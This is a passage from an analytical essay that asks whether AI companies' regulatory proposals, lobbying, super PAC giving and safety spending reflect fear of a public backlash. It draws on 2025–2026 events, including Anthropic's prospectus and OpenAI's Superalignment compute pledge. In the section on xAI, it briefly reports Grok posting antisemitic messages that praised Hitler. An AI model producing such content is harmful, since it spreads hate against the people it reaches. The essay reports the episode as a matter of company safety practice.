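1. The rule a company proposes would cost that company little.
2. The rule would cost its rivals more.
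3. The company knows this.
4. Therefore, the fear it professes is a pretext.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the premises show that the company would profit from the rule, but not that it would stop wanting the rule if the profit disappeared. In Yandle's terms, the same company can be both a Baptist, who supports a rule on principle, and a bootlegger, who profits from it. An airline that maintains its planes well might want compulsory inspections because it fears crashes, and also be pleased when inspectors ground a careless competitor.

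Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts most of the argument but not its conclusion. He thinks that Amodei is sincere, and that his proposals all benefit Anthropic, partly because they would make other companies adopt testing that Anthropic already does. Karpf concludes that the industry shouldn't shape its own regulation even if its leaders mean well, which is a serious objection to the proposals.

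To show the fear is a pretext, critics would need a case where protecting the public and hurting rivals call for different rules. Suppose a legislature offered a company two bills that reduced the danger equally, one covering every developer and the other only the largest. A company that wanted an advantage over startups would prefer the broader bill, while one worried only about the danger would have no reason to. An internal memo about shutting out competitors would also help the critics, as would proof that the company secretly skipped tests it wanted to make compulsory. Sacks suggested a simpler test in September 2026. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that he asked why AI companies need the government's permission to slow down.

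In August 2026, the investor Gavin Baker said people he trusted had told him that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Kahn (2026) reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI,’* that Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense," and that Sacks noted Amodei hadn't addressed it himself. A secondhand remark from unnamed people is weak evidence. Even if Amodei said it, it would show that he was enormously ambitious, but not that he made up the dangers.

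### Three proposals from the summer of 2026

In June and July 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a plan for regulating the most capable models. We can check the premises about cost against these plans.

Anthropic's June framework was the most detailed. It would require large developers to test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Each developer would publish a risk report at least every six months. An outside evaluator would see the unredacted report and the company's most capable models, and could publish its disagreements. Fines would rise with a company's worldwide revenue. Under one option, a government agency could stop a company from releasing more models until it had corrected a violation. In extreme cases, it could also make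 the company restrict models already in use. Amodei compared this to the Federal Aviation Administration's control over aircraft.

Altman published his proposal in the Financial Times on July 1. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) quotes him as wanting a forum that would set standards, analyze risks impartially, and make AI available to countries and companies that follow the rules. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compared the forum to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The forum would certify countries and companies, using access to frontier models and markets as leverage.

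Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, followed on July 14 with a plan for a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private, industry-funded organization that oversees American brokers under government supervision. Developers would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). He wanted the body to start work within months. It could coordinate a slowdown in development if it found major risks, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026).

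The idea had supporters in government. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-style proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop (cited in Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*).

### What the plans would cost their authors

Anthropic already does much of the testing and reporting that its proposed framework would require, so much of the proposal would add little to its burden. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a review of state and foreign AI legislation through June 2026, found that modest state bills close to industry practice had become law while the strictest ones had failed.

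A power to block releases would cost companies much more. Kahn reported that Anthropic's revenue had reached a rate of $65 billion a year by August. If a new model would raise that by 10%, a 30-day block would cost Anthropic about $530 million. A company with $500 million in annual revenue that expected the same 10% rise would lose about $4 million, the same share of its revenue. Large companies therefore have no special advantage in bearing this cost.

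Anthropic kept asking for this power even after the June order against its own models had shown how disruptive it could be. In its framework, the company suggested several limits, such as letting the agency act only on listed violations and requiring it to treat equally capable models alike. These limits would protect Anthropic's competitors as well as Anthropic.

Outside evaluation could be a burden on AI companies or a formality. Karpf worries that evaluators who work inside an AI company, and earn a fraction of what its employees do, will eventually apply for jobs there. Anthropic anticipated some of this in its framework, which suggested waiting periods before evaluators could join a developer, a common fund to pay them, and random assignment in the most important cases so that companies couldn't pick a lenient evaluator. The weaker October draft, which let evaluators certify themselves,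 supports the critics' charge better than the framework does.

Hassabis's plan would put little burden on Google at first. A developer could share a model while finishing its own tests, so the review might not delay the release, and a company that disliked the arrangement could leave. The plan would become a heavy burden if the reviews became compulsory or the body called for a slowdown. The burden of Altman's proposal is hard to estimate because the forum would write most of the rules later.

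### What they would cost everyone else

On November 30, 2026, Sacks argued that safety rules would impose costs that rich companies can afford more easily than poor ones. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reported that he objected to a threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations, about a hundredth of what the leading models now take to train. He said smaller developers would have to follow rules meant for much more advanced systems.

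The economics behind the charge is sound, because testing a model for its ability to help make a biological weapon costs about the same whether a thousand people use the model or a hundred million do. If testing, reports and evaluators cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.03% of Anthropic's annual revenue but 4% of the revenue of a company that takes in $500 million.

The objection is weaker against the June framework, because a company would also have to pass a second threshold of more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly spending on AI research and development. A startup with $50 million in revenue and a $200 million research budget would be exempt, however much computation its model took. SB 1047's $100 million minimum for training costs had a similar purpose. The exemption also addresses Reason's complaint about newcomers, at least until they become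 large.

Sacks had a better point in October, when he wrote that Anthropic's draft bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley." 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces part of the post, in which he allowed that some of the ideas could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies. Computation gets cheaper and AI companies grow, so a fixed threshold will cover more of them each year. The June framework adjusted the revenue figure only for inflation, but it also called for a government agency to review the criteria at least annually, so whether the rules stay narrow would depend on that agency.

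Amodei had replied to the capture charge in an August post on X. He said Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones, and he pointed to exemptions based on revenue or training costs. As Ma reported, he agreed that AI tends to concentrate power, but attributed this to the technology, since models improve as developers spend more on them. He added that institutions such as courts can spread power, so rules could restrain the largest companies and still allow models that anyone can download.

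Sacks answered that a "DMV for AI" would leave models waiting in long queues for approval and handicap the United States against China. Kahn sided mostly with Amodei. He wrote that restaurant chains probably find it easier than small restaurants to comply with food safety rules, but that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants.

Amodei is right that regulation need not concentrate power. But his exemptions protect only small companies, and Anthropic's main rivals, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, are too large to qualify. A rule that binds only large developers could still help Anthropic if Anthropic already does more of the required work than those rivals do. An order to restrict a released model would also be much harder to carry out for a company that, like Meta, lets people download its models. The claim that the rule would burden rivals more than Anthropic is therefore mostly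 wrong about startups but could be right about some of the largest companies.

Altman's and Hassabis's plans might be harder on startups than on large AI companies. Axios observed that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to handle a complicated certification process, while startups and open-source developers would find it more difficult. Altman's plan also makes access to frontier models a reward for following the rules. That could work well against a reckless developer, but it would also put pressure on any company that depends on someone else's model.

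The companies surely know who would bear these costs, and Amodei's reply shows that he has thought about it in some detail. So have his critics, some of whom have money at stake. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* pointed out that Sacks made much of his fortune by investing in technology companies. Reid Hoffman, who defended Anthropic against Sacks in 2025, is a partner at a firm that he said had invested in Anthropic.

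### Research on industry influence

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024 about industry influence. The experts included current and former congressional staff, academics and think tank researchers, mostly in the United States. The team didn't approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed the experts a list of ways to influence policy and asked which ones mattered most in AI.

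Agenda-setting (influencing which problems and solutions policymakers discuss) came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence through academic research in 10, and control over information in 9. Some experts thought voluntary policies such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set the agenda for regulation, as Anthropic had openly intended.

Most of the experts worried that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted it mattered. One said developers weren't seeking such an advantage because they hadn't yet turned their models into successful products, a claim that is clearly out of date. The other said regulatory barriers matter little when training a model costs a billion dollars, which is still a good argument. A former congressional staffer described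 the strategy that Sacks suspects, in which large companies get their existing practices written into law so that competitors have to match them.

We can't tell from seventeen interviews how common that strategy is, and they took place before any of the 2026 proposals. Wei and colleagues also define capture by its results, as policy that harms the public interest because of industry influence, so whether a company has captured a regulator doesn't depend on its sincerity. Most of the experts did not think companies had captured American AI policy by early 2024.

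Newer work also finds more resistance to rules than enthusiasm for them. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, lists 27 methods of capture and identifies 249 instances in 100 news articles, 75 of which came from Reuters. The arguments that most often accompanied them were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest is at stake. Companies that exaggerate danger to get strict rules would be unlikely to make these their main arguments. However, the study covers what journalists chose to report, and Birhane and colleagues say it doesn't measure how much capture occurs.

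*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 paper that opposes a central AI regulator, similarly argues that technology companies have very rarely lobbied in recent decades for rules that would shut out competitors. If that is right, it would be unusual for Anthropic to do so, but AI companies could still behave differently from their predecessors.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for capture in 2,664 substantial public comments about AI that companies, universities, advocacy groups and others had sent to federal agencies. The study used language models to extract the evidence each comment cited. Businesses cited less evidence than other commenters did in comments of the same length, which counts against the theory that companies capture regulators by overwhelming them with technical information. The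 study found little sign of capture through comments alone, but companies may prefer to influence agencies in meetings, which leave fewer documents for researchers to study.

### Danger as an advertisement, or as a way to soften the rules

Warnings about AI might also help to sell it, since a model that could disrupt the financial system sounds worth paying for. When Anthropic released its June framework, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse the company of using frightening scenarios as a marketing ploy. The journalist Anderson Cooper had told Amodei in 2025 that some people considered his warnings "safety theater" that was good for business. Amodei replied that the company would not always be right but was making the best judgments it could.

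Baker made the opposite complaint, that Amodei's warnings turn the public against AI and make business harder for the whole industry. Both complaints could be true, since the same warning might impress a corporate customer and alarm a voter. But there is little evidence that the warnings increase sales. Anthropic's revenue rose more than sevenfold between the end of 2025 and August 2026, and Kahn attributes much of that growth to demand for its coding tools. The warnings about Mythos may even have hurt the business, since they worried officials in the months before those officials restricted it.

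A company might instead emphasize danger so that it can help write, and soften, rules that are coming anyway. Tran and colleagues cite work by Yew and Judge showing that technical claims about AI safety can steer oversight toward voluntary standards that suit AI companies. At a G7 meeting in June 2026, AI executives proposed to share some oversight duties with governments through common standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended that the governments accept the offer only if governments and civil society helped set the standards and the standards were enforceable.

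This suspicion fits OpenAI better than the capture argument does. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a policy framework that OpenAI published about a week before Anthropic's. It found that OpenAI had worked out preemption of state laws much more fully than the thresholds, the measurement methods or the organizations that would assess models. A company that wanted to soften regulation would do the same, detailing its relief from state laws and leaving its duties for later. OpenAI could reply that AI risks are hard to measure and that preemption is easier to draft.

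Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reported that Encode's Nathan Calvin had accused OpenAI of using intimidation to undermine SB 53 and of using its lawsuit with Musk as a pretext to target critics. If he is right, OpenAI fought a mild law much harder than its polite letter to Newsom suggested.

Axios judged that the ideas in Anthropic's June framework went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, so the framework doesn't look like an attempt to soften rules that were already on the way. Amodei was mostly hoping to use a backlash that had already begun, rather than to prevent one. In the essay Anthropic published with the framework, he described the public backlash against unregulated AI as part of a "window of opportunity," because it had made policymakers unusually open to new rules. He called public concern a form of democratic accountability,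 and worried only that it might turn into "formless anger and violence."

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that lawmakers who hurry to protect the public from a new technology may open the way to regulatory capture, because they depend on the industry's expertise. Public anger can therefore give a company more influence over the rules, whether or not the company is sincere.

However, a company that tries to soften rules must believe they are coming, which was a reasonable belief after the government's interventions in June 2026. If a developer proposed a mild rule that summer because it feared a harsher one, it was acting on fear of a backlash.

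## Spending on safety compared with spending on politics

A regulatory proposal costs a company little to write, so the company's budget may be a better guide to what it fears. In the invented example of a company that could protect itself from harsh rules through either safety work or lobbying, lobbying was the better investment. It is hard to tell whether real AI companies make the same choice, because federal law requires them to report their lobbying every quarter, but no American law requires them to report what they spend on safety.

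### What companies have disclosed about safety

Frontier developers rarely publish a safety budget. They sometimes disclose a headcount, a share of computing power or the size of a grant, but these don't add up to a total.

In August 2024, members of Google DeepMind's main team working on catastrophic risks wrote that the team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by 37% so far in 2024. They didn't say how large it was, and a team of ten can grow that fast by hiring four people. The same month, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that the number of people at OpenAI working on the safety of future, more powerful systems had fallen from about 30 to about 16. His count omitted employees who deal with everyday misuse, and some of those who left went to work on safety at Anthropic. Outsiders know even less about safety staffing at Meta and xAI.

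Headcounts are also becoming less useful as a measure of safety work. Anthropic told investors in October 2026 that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A company could now double its safety work without hiring anyone, or keep its safety staff and give them too little computing power to get much done.

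Grants to outsiders are easier to count, and they are small. In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced a safety research fund of just over $10 million, some of it from philanthropists. That December, OpenAI started a $10 million grant program with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. In February 2026 OpenAI gave about $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund set up by the British government's AI Security Institute. The nonprofit foundation that controls OpenAI has promised $25 billion, but that covers curing diseases as well as protecting society from AI, and the foundation didn't say in its announcement how it would divide the money.

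Independent ratings don't show how much AI companies spend on safety. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, grades the companies' safety policies and practices, not their budgets. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic the best overall grade, a C+, and gave no company more than a D for its plans to control very advanced AI. A company can publish a good policy without spending much, and one that spends heavily on unpublished research may get little credit for it.

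### OpenAI's 20% pledge

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI promised to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new safety team called Superalignment. The team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike, had four years to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves.

The pledge applied only to computing power OpenAI had already secured, so its share of the total would shrink as the company acquired more. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units in July 2023 and tripled its supply every year, which is an invented but plausible rate. The 20 pledged units would fall from 20% of the total to 6.7% after one year, 2.2% after two and 0.7% after three. OpenAI could have kept its promise and still devoted less than 1% of its computing power to the problem by July 2026.

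According to people who worked with the team, OpenAI didn't provide even that much. Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote on X that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products." OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its other members to different groups. A few days later, Fortune cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team who said that the team's computing budget had never come close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. Fortune's sources were anonymous, but Leike complained publicly and was in a position to know.

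That July, five senators asked OpenAI whether it still planned to honor the pledge. Jason Kwon replied for OpenAI that the commitment ran over several years and had always applied to safety work across the company, not to one team. This is a strained reading, because OpenAI had announced the team and made the promise in the same sentence. Altman then repeated on X that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company. He left out "secured to date," which made the promise sound bigger. But he didn't define safety efforts, and the promise could be easy to keep if training a chatbot to refuse rude requests counts. Neither he nor Kwon gave a figure that outsiders could check.

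The pledge is poor evidence that fear of a backlash changed OpenAI's spending. OpenAI made it less than two months after Altman testified to the Senate about regulating AI, so it may have feared a backlash, but it may instead have wanted to impress legislators or been honestly worried about superintelligence. The shortfall came to light while California was debating SB 1047, when a broken safety promise could do the most political damage. A company very afraid of a backlash should have found the chips, though OpenAI may have assumed that nobody outside would learn how many the team was getting, and nobody did until people quit. OpenAI renewed the promise when the senators wrote, so political pressure clearly affected what it said, but we can't tell whether it affected how OpenAI used its computers.

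### Lobbying in Washington

OpenAI spent $2.22 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, nearly twice as much as before, and Anthropic spent $3.53 million, nearly three times as much. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, roughly what they had spent in earlier years. These figures come from the Financial Times, as summarized in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Anthropic alone spent more than Nvidia in the second quarter, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026).

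Lobbying rose again that summer. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) links the third-quarter jump to criticism of the industry from both parties and the prospect of more regulation. Meta spent $5.9 million that quarter, more than any other large technology company (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026).

We would expect this timing if the companies were reacting to a political threat. But OpenAI and Anthropic are also young and growing very quickly, and lobbyists told the Financial Times that AI companies were building a more permanent presence in Washington. Google and Microsoft already had one, which may be why their spending hardly changed. If fear of a backlash were driving spending at all four companies, we would expect at least some increase from Google and Microsoft too.

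Anthropic's lobbying has also grown more slowly than its sales. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter. At that rate, about half an hour of revenue covers six months of its federal lobbying. A company this rich can afford to lobby even on its minor fears, so the size of its lobbying budget is weak evidence of how strong any of those fears is.

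The disclosures have other limits. Companies must list the subjects they lobbied on, but not which side they took. The reports leave out lobbying in state capitals, even though much of the fight is over state laws. Dues to trade associations can also pay for lobbying that appears under the association's name. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) included those associations and counted $20 million in the first quarter for 11 technology, social media and AI companies. Much of that money probably had nothing to do with frontier AI. Meta, for example, also has a stake in laws on social media and children.

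### Super PACs in the 2026 elections

The sums spent on elections were larger. Most of the money went through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI developers, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to super PACs and to groups that don't disclose their donors.

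That total combines people who wanted opposite things. It also groups OpenAI with its executives. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) does the same when it describes the largest super PAC network, Leading the Future, as backed by OpenAI. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports more precisely that the money came from OpenAI's president and its investors. The president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave the network $25 million in 2025. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz was the other main early donor. Brockman's gift is good evidence of what he wants but weaker evidence of what OpenAI wants, although a company's president is unlikely to spend that much on a cause he thinks would hurt the company.

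Leading the Future began in August 2025 and set out to block state AI laws and punish the legislators who wrote them. It copied Fairshake, a super PAC funded by cryptocurrency companies, which spent heavily in 2024 against candidates who favored strict rules and for friendly ones from both parties. This approach works partly by deterrence, because a legislator who sees a colleague lose may drop a bill without anyone spending money on the next race.

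A rival network, Public First, started a few months later and supports stricter rules. Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a nonprofit in the network, and Reuters reported another $20 million gift in July. According to Sledge, Anthropic required that its money not be spent on elections. The restriction may matter less than it seems to, because if Anthropic's money pays for a group's policy work, the group can use more of its other donations to support candidates.

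Meta set up its own committees for state elections. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that the company planned to spend $65 million through them, helping Republicans in some states and Democrats in others. Unlike Brockman's gift, this is corporate money, so it is direct evidence of what a developer was willing to pay for. A company that expects states to write the rules has good reason to try to influence who gets elected to their legislatures, but it would have that reason whether it feared a backlash after an accident or simply disliked regulation.

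The two national networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million, or 42%, on one House seat in New York, where Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, was running. That was twice as much as the Frontier Model Forum's safety fund had at its launch. Some of the money supported Bores and some opposed him, and he lost in June. He later said the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI," as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

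After that, the networks pulled back. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election. By October 26, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million in the bank. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the networks had realized how unpopular AI had become. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that campaigns against corporate influence, said the companies had underestimated how much the public despised new data centers.

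If the experts are right, this is one of the clearest cases so far of a backlash changing what people in the industry did. But the backlash had already begun, and they responded by becoming less visible, which does not make AI models any safer. Leading the Future also sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog group says broke disclosure rules. The network would have reason to do this if it feared that its name would hurt the candidates it supported.

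The super PACs may have chosen safe races simply because backing likely winners earns them grateful members of Congress and a good record to advertise. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that AI and cryptocurrency super PACs, which together spent $250 million, won every safe race they entered, while most of their money in competitive races went to losers. Leading the Future may also have been saving money for the next election. But neither explanation accounts very well for the change after June, since the networks had spent heavily on close primary races.

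The side that wanted fewer rules did poorly. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, including the South Carolina candidate who was their biggest bet of the general election. Public First called the outcome "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts," though it has an obvious interest in that reading.

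### What pattern would count as evidence?

Comparing how much a developer spends on safety and on politics doesn't show which it cares about more, because safety work is more expensive. A few dozen lobbyists can talk to most of Congress, while testing and training models takes expensive chips. If a developer employed 100 safety researchers at a full cost of $1 million each, it would spend $100 million a year, more than ten times what either Anthropic or OpenAI pays federal lobbyists at the 2026 rate, but this wouldn't mean it cared ten times as much about safety as about politics.

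Safety spending is also hard to separate from product development. Training a model to follow instructions makes it less likely to do damage and easier to sell. Security that keeps a foreign government from stealing a model also protects a trade secret. Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, faced this problem when they reviewed 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. For each kind of research, they asked whether a company would have reason to do it anyway because it improved the product, helped the company's reputation or eased the burden of regulation. Spending on work without these benefits would be the most informative, but companies don't report it separately.

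We know fairly well how much the AI industry spends on politics, but the money pays for conflicting goals. Anthropic's gifts and Leading the Future's advertisements both count as AI industry spending, even though they partly worked against each other. A company that spends money to push for stricter rules could fear a backlash, worry about the harm itself or want to burden rivals.

A record of safety spending over time would help show whether companies act on fear of a backlash. Suppose a company spends $100 million on safety when its revenue is $10 billion. The next year its revenue doubles and it spends $200 million, so safety spending has grown in line with revenue. The year after that, revenue is flat, Congress comes close to passing a strict law, and safety spending rises to $300 million. The last increase would be evidence that the threat of regulation mattered, unless the company also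 built a much more dangerous model that year.

Recent events in the United States came close to this experiment. The threat of federal regulation fell in 2025, when a new administration wanted fewer rules and the House voted for the ten-year moratorium, and it grew again in 2026. Models kept improving throughout 2025. A company that mainly feared American lawmakers would probably have let safety's share of its computing power fall in 2025 and raised it in 2026, while a company worried about the harm itself would probably have raised it in both years. The test is imperfect because the threat did not fall everywhere. The European Union's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025.

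Nobody outside the companies can run the test, because it requires the share of spending that went to safety each quarter, and even SB 53 doesn't make developers publish their safety budgets. For now, a study like the one of polluting factories isn't possible. That study used a public count of toxic releases from thousands of factories in many states, and there are only about five frontier developers.

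### What Anthropic told investors

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic made public its prospectus, the document a company must file before selling shares to the public.

A prospectus must list the main risks to the business. Once the filing takes effect, the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue over false or misleading statements and important omissions in it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) had not taken effect when it was published, but the company's lawyers would have written it with those lawsuits in mind. It is therefore better evidence of what Anthropic believes than an executive's speech, which is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit.

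A company can end up in court for leaving out a risk, though, and faces little penalty for listing a remote one. Risks take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies share offerings, pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. So we can infer from a listed risk that Anthropic considers it possible, but not how likely Anthropic thinks it is.

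The passage closest to the backlash argument is about accidents. Anthropic told investors that any safety controversy or incident, "whether actual or perceived, and regardless of fault," could seriously damage its business. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) has the longest extracts. "Regardless of fault" could cover a rival's accident, though Anthropic may have had in mind a customer who misuses its own model. Anthropic also wrote that a catastrophe might cost more than the whole insurance industry could cover, which gives it a financial reason for caution even if no new law follows.

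Most of what Anthropic wrote about politics describes a different danger, that officials will single out one company for what it says. It warned that its public positions on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action." According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, the company listed possible investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government contracts or in visa decisions for its staff. It also listed the return of export controls and the FTC's inquiry. Officials could single out a company this way without an accident, and its rivals might even benefit.

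Anthropic had good reason for that fear after the June order and its dispute with the Pentagon, which had labeled it a supply-chain risk. Yet it told investors, under legal liability, that it feared a backlash but expected to keep backing political groups and speaking out on AI policy. If that fear were Anthropic's strongest motive, the easiest response would be to say less.

Anthropic also wrote that the rules it supports could raise its costs or "slow our growth relative to competitors." That is hard to reconcile with the charge that it wants regulation in order to beat those competitors. But "could" commits the company to very little, and a lawyer would have included the sentence whatever the executives privately expected. Anthropic also says regulators have already used its disclosures to justify scrutinizing it more closely than less transparent companies. This is stronger evidence because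 it describes a disadvantage that openness has already brought, one that gives a company that fears a backlash a reason to publish less about its models' failures.

Anthropic wrote its IPO filing for investors and their lawyers, and some readers thought it had held back. Mowshowitz thought the company played down the danger and its willingness to pay for safety because it wanted to sound like a normal company. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that it wrote little about the risks to everyone else. That is a fair criticism of what the law requires. But the narrow focus helps in judging fear of a backlash, because the question is how Anthropic thinks a hostile reaction would harm the company.

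The filing may have limited what executives could say elsewhere. Lansing suggests that Amodei had little choice but to agree publicly with a whistleblower's safety concerns in September, because a draft confirming them was already on file. But Amodei had been giving similar warnings for years before there was a prospectus, so the filing probably explains little of what he says.

A second developer's prospectus allows a rough comparison. In August, Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash* cited a CNBC report that Anthropic would treat public hostility to AI as a key risk, and noted that SpaceX, which owns xAI, had not focused on it in its own prospectus. Both companies face the same liability for omitting something important from a prospectus. SpaceX also sells rocket launches and satellite internet, so anger at AI threatens a smaller part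 of its business. It may also be less worried about public opinion than Anthropic is. If so, it has one less reason to spend money on avoiding an accident.

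## How companies respond when a competitor has a safety failure

Anthropic's prospectus warned that a safety incident could hurt the company even if it was not at fault. A developer that believes this should respond to a rival's accident by pressing the rival to improve, sharing information about what went wrong, and tightening its own practices. A developer that expects only the company at fault to suffer might stay silent, use the accident in its marketing, or relax its own standards to keep up with a less careful rival.

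Each response can have causes other than fear of a backlash. A company may criticize a careless rival to win its customers, or tighten its own testing because both companies used the same contractor. Silence is especially hard to interpret. A developer that thinks voters can't tell AI companies apart may avoid mentioning a rival's accident because commenting would put its own name in the news. It may also stay silent in the hope that someone else will press the rival to improve.

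### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

On April 15, 2025, OpenAI published a new version of its safety framework, which said that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements." It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, then announce the adjustment publicly. It would also check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and would keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

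A company that fears a shared backlash might still relax its safeguards because a rival has none, since its own precautions then do less to prevent harsh rules. Suppose two developers each have an independent 5% chance of an accident, and an accident at either one brings harsh rules for both. If one developer cuts its own chance to 3%, the chance of harsh rules falls from 9.75% to 7.85%, a drop of 1.9 percentage points. If the rival instead has a 50% chance of an accident, the same precaution lowers the chance of harsh rules from 52.5% to 51.5%, a drop of only 1 point.

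A reckless rival roughly halves the protection that a developer's own precautions give it against a backlash, and makes restraining the rival far more valuable. Halving the rival's chance of an accident would cut the chance of harsh rules to about 29%. A developer that fears a backlash might therefore relax its own safeguards, but it should also try hard to restrain the rival, and OpenAI's clause didn't mention doing that.

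The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones, but Anthropic promised in that case to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. That promise is closer to what we would expect from a company that fears a backlash, although Anthropic's stated reason was the danger to the world. Both clauses only gave permission, so they show what the companies were planning for but not how they would have used that permission.

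### Criticism of xAI over Grok 4

xAI soon gave its rivals something to react to. On July 8, 2025, its chatbot, Grok, posted antisemitic messages on X and praised Hitler. The next day xAI released a new model, Grok 4, without a system card, the report in which a developer describes the safety tests it ran on a new model.

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist working on safety at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible." He wrote that he had hesitated to comment because he worked for a competitor, but that his criticism wasn't about competition. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said it was reckless of xAI not to publish the report. He admitted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had problems with their own releases, but said they at least did something to test models before release and write down the results.

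Both men posted on their own accounts, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic made the complaint officially. Employees can care about a danger their company has decided not to discuss, and they have less reason to worry about provoking a lawsuit or an argument over the company's own record. OpenAI's record had gaps, such as its release of GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, which it justified by saying the model wasn't a frontier model. Google had published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after making the model available.

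xAI published a safety report for Grok 4 in August. The criticism may have helped, but reporters had also been asking about it, and the California legislature was considering SB 53, which would make such reports compulsory.

The companies may have kept quiet because they saw little danger to themselves. On July 14, less than a week after the antisemitic posts, the Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each for xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. If a major customer was still willing to hire xAI, its rivals had little reason to expect punishment for xAI's failure.

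### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of safety tests they had run on each other's models earlier that summer. No particular accident prompted the testing. Each company ran its own tests on models the other had already released, with some of the usual external safeguards relaxed.

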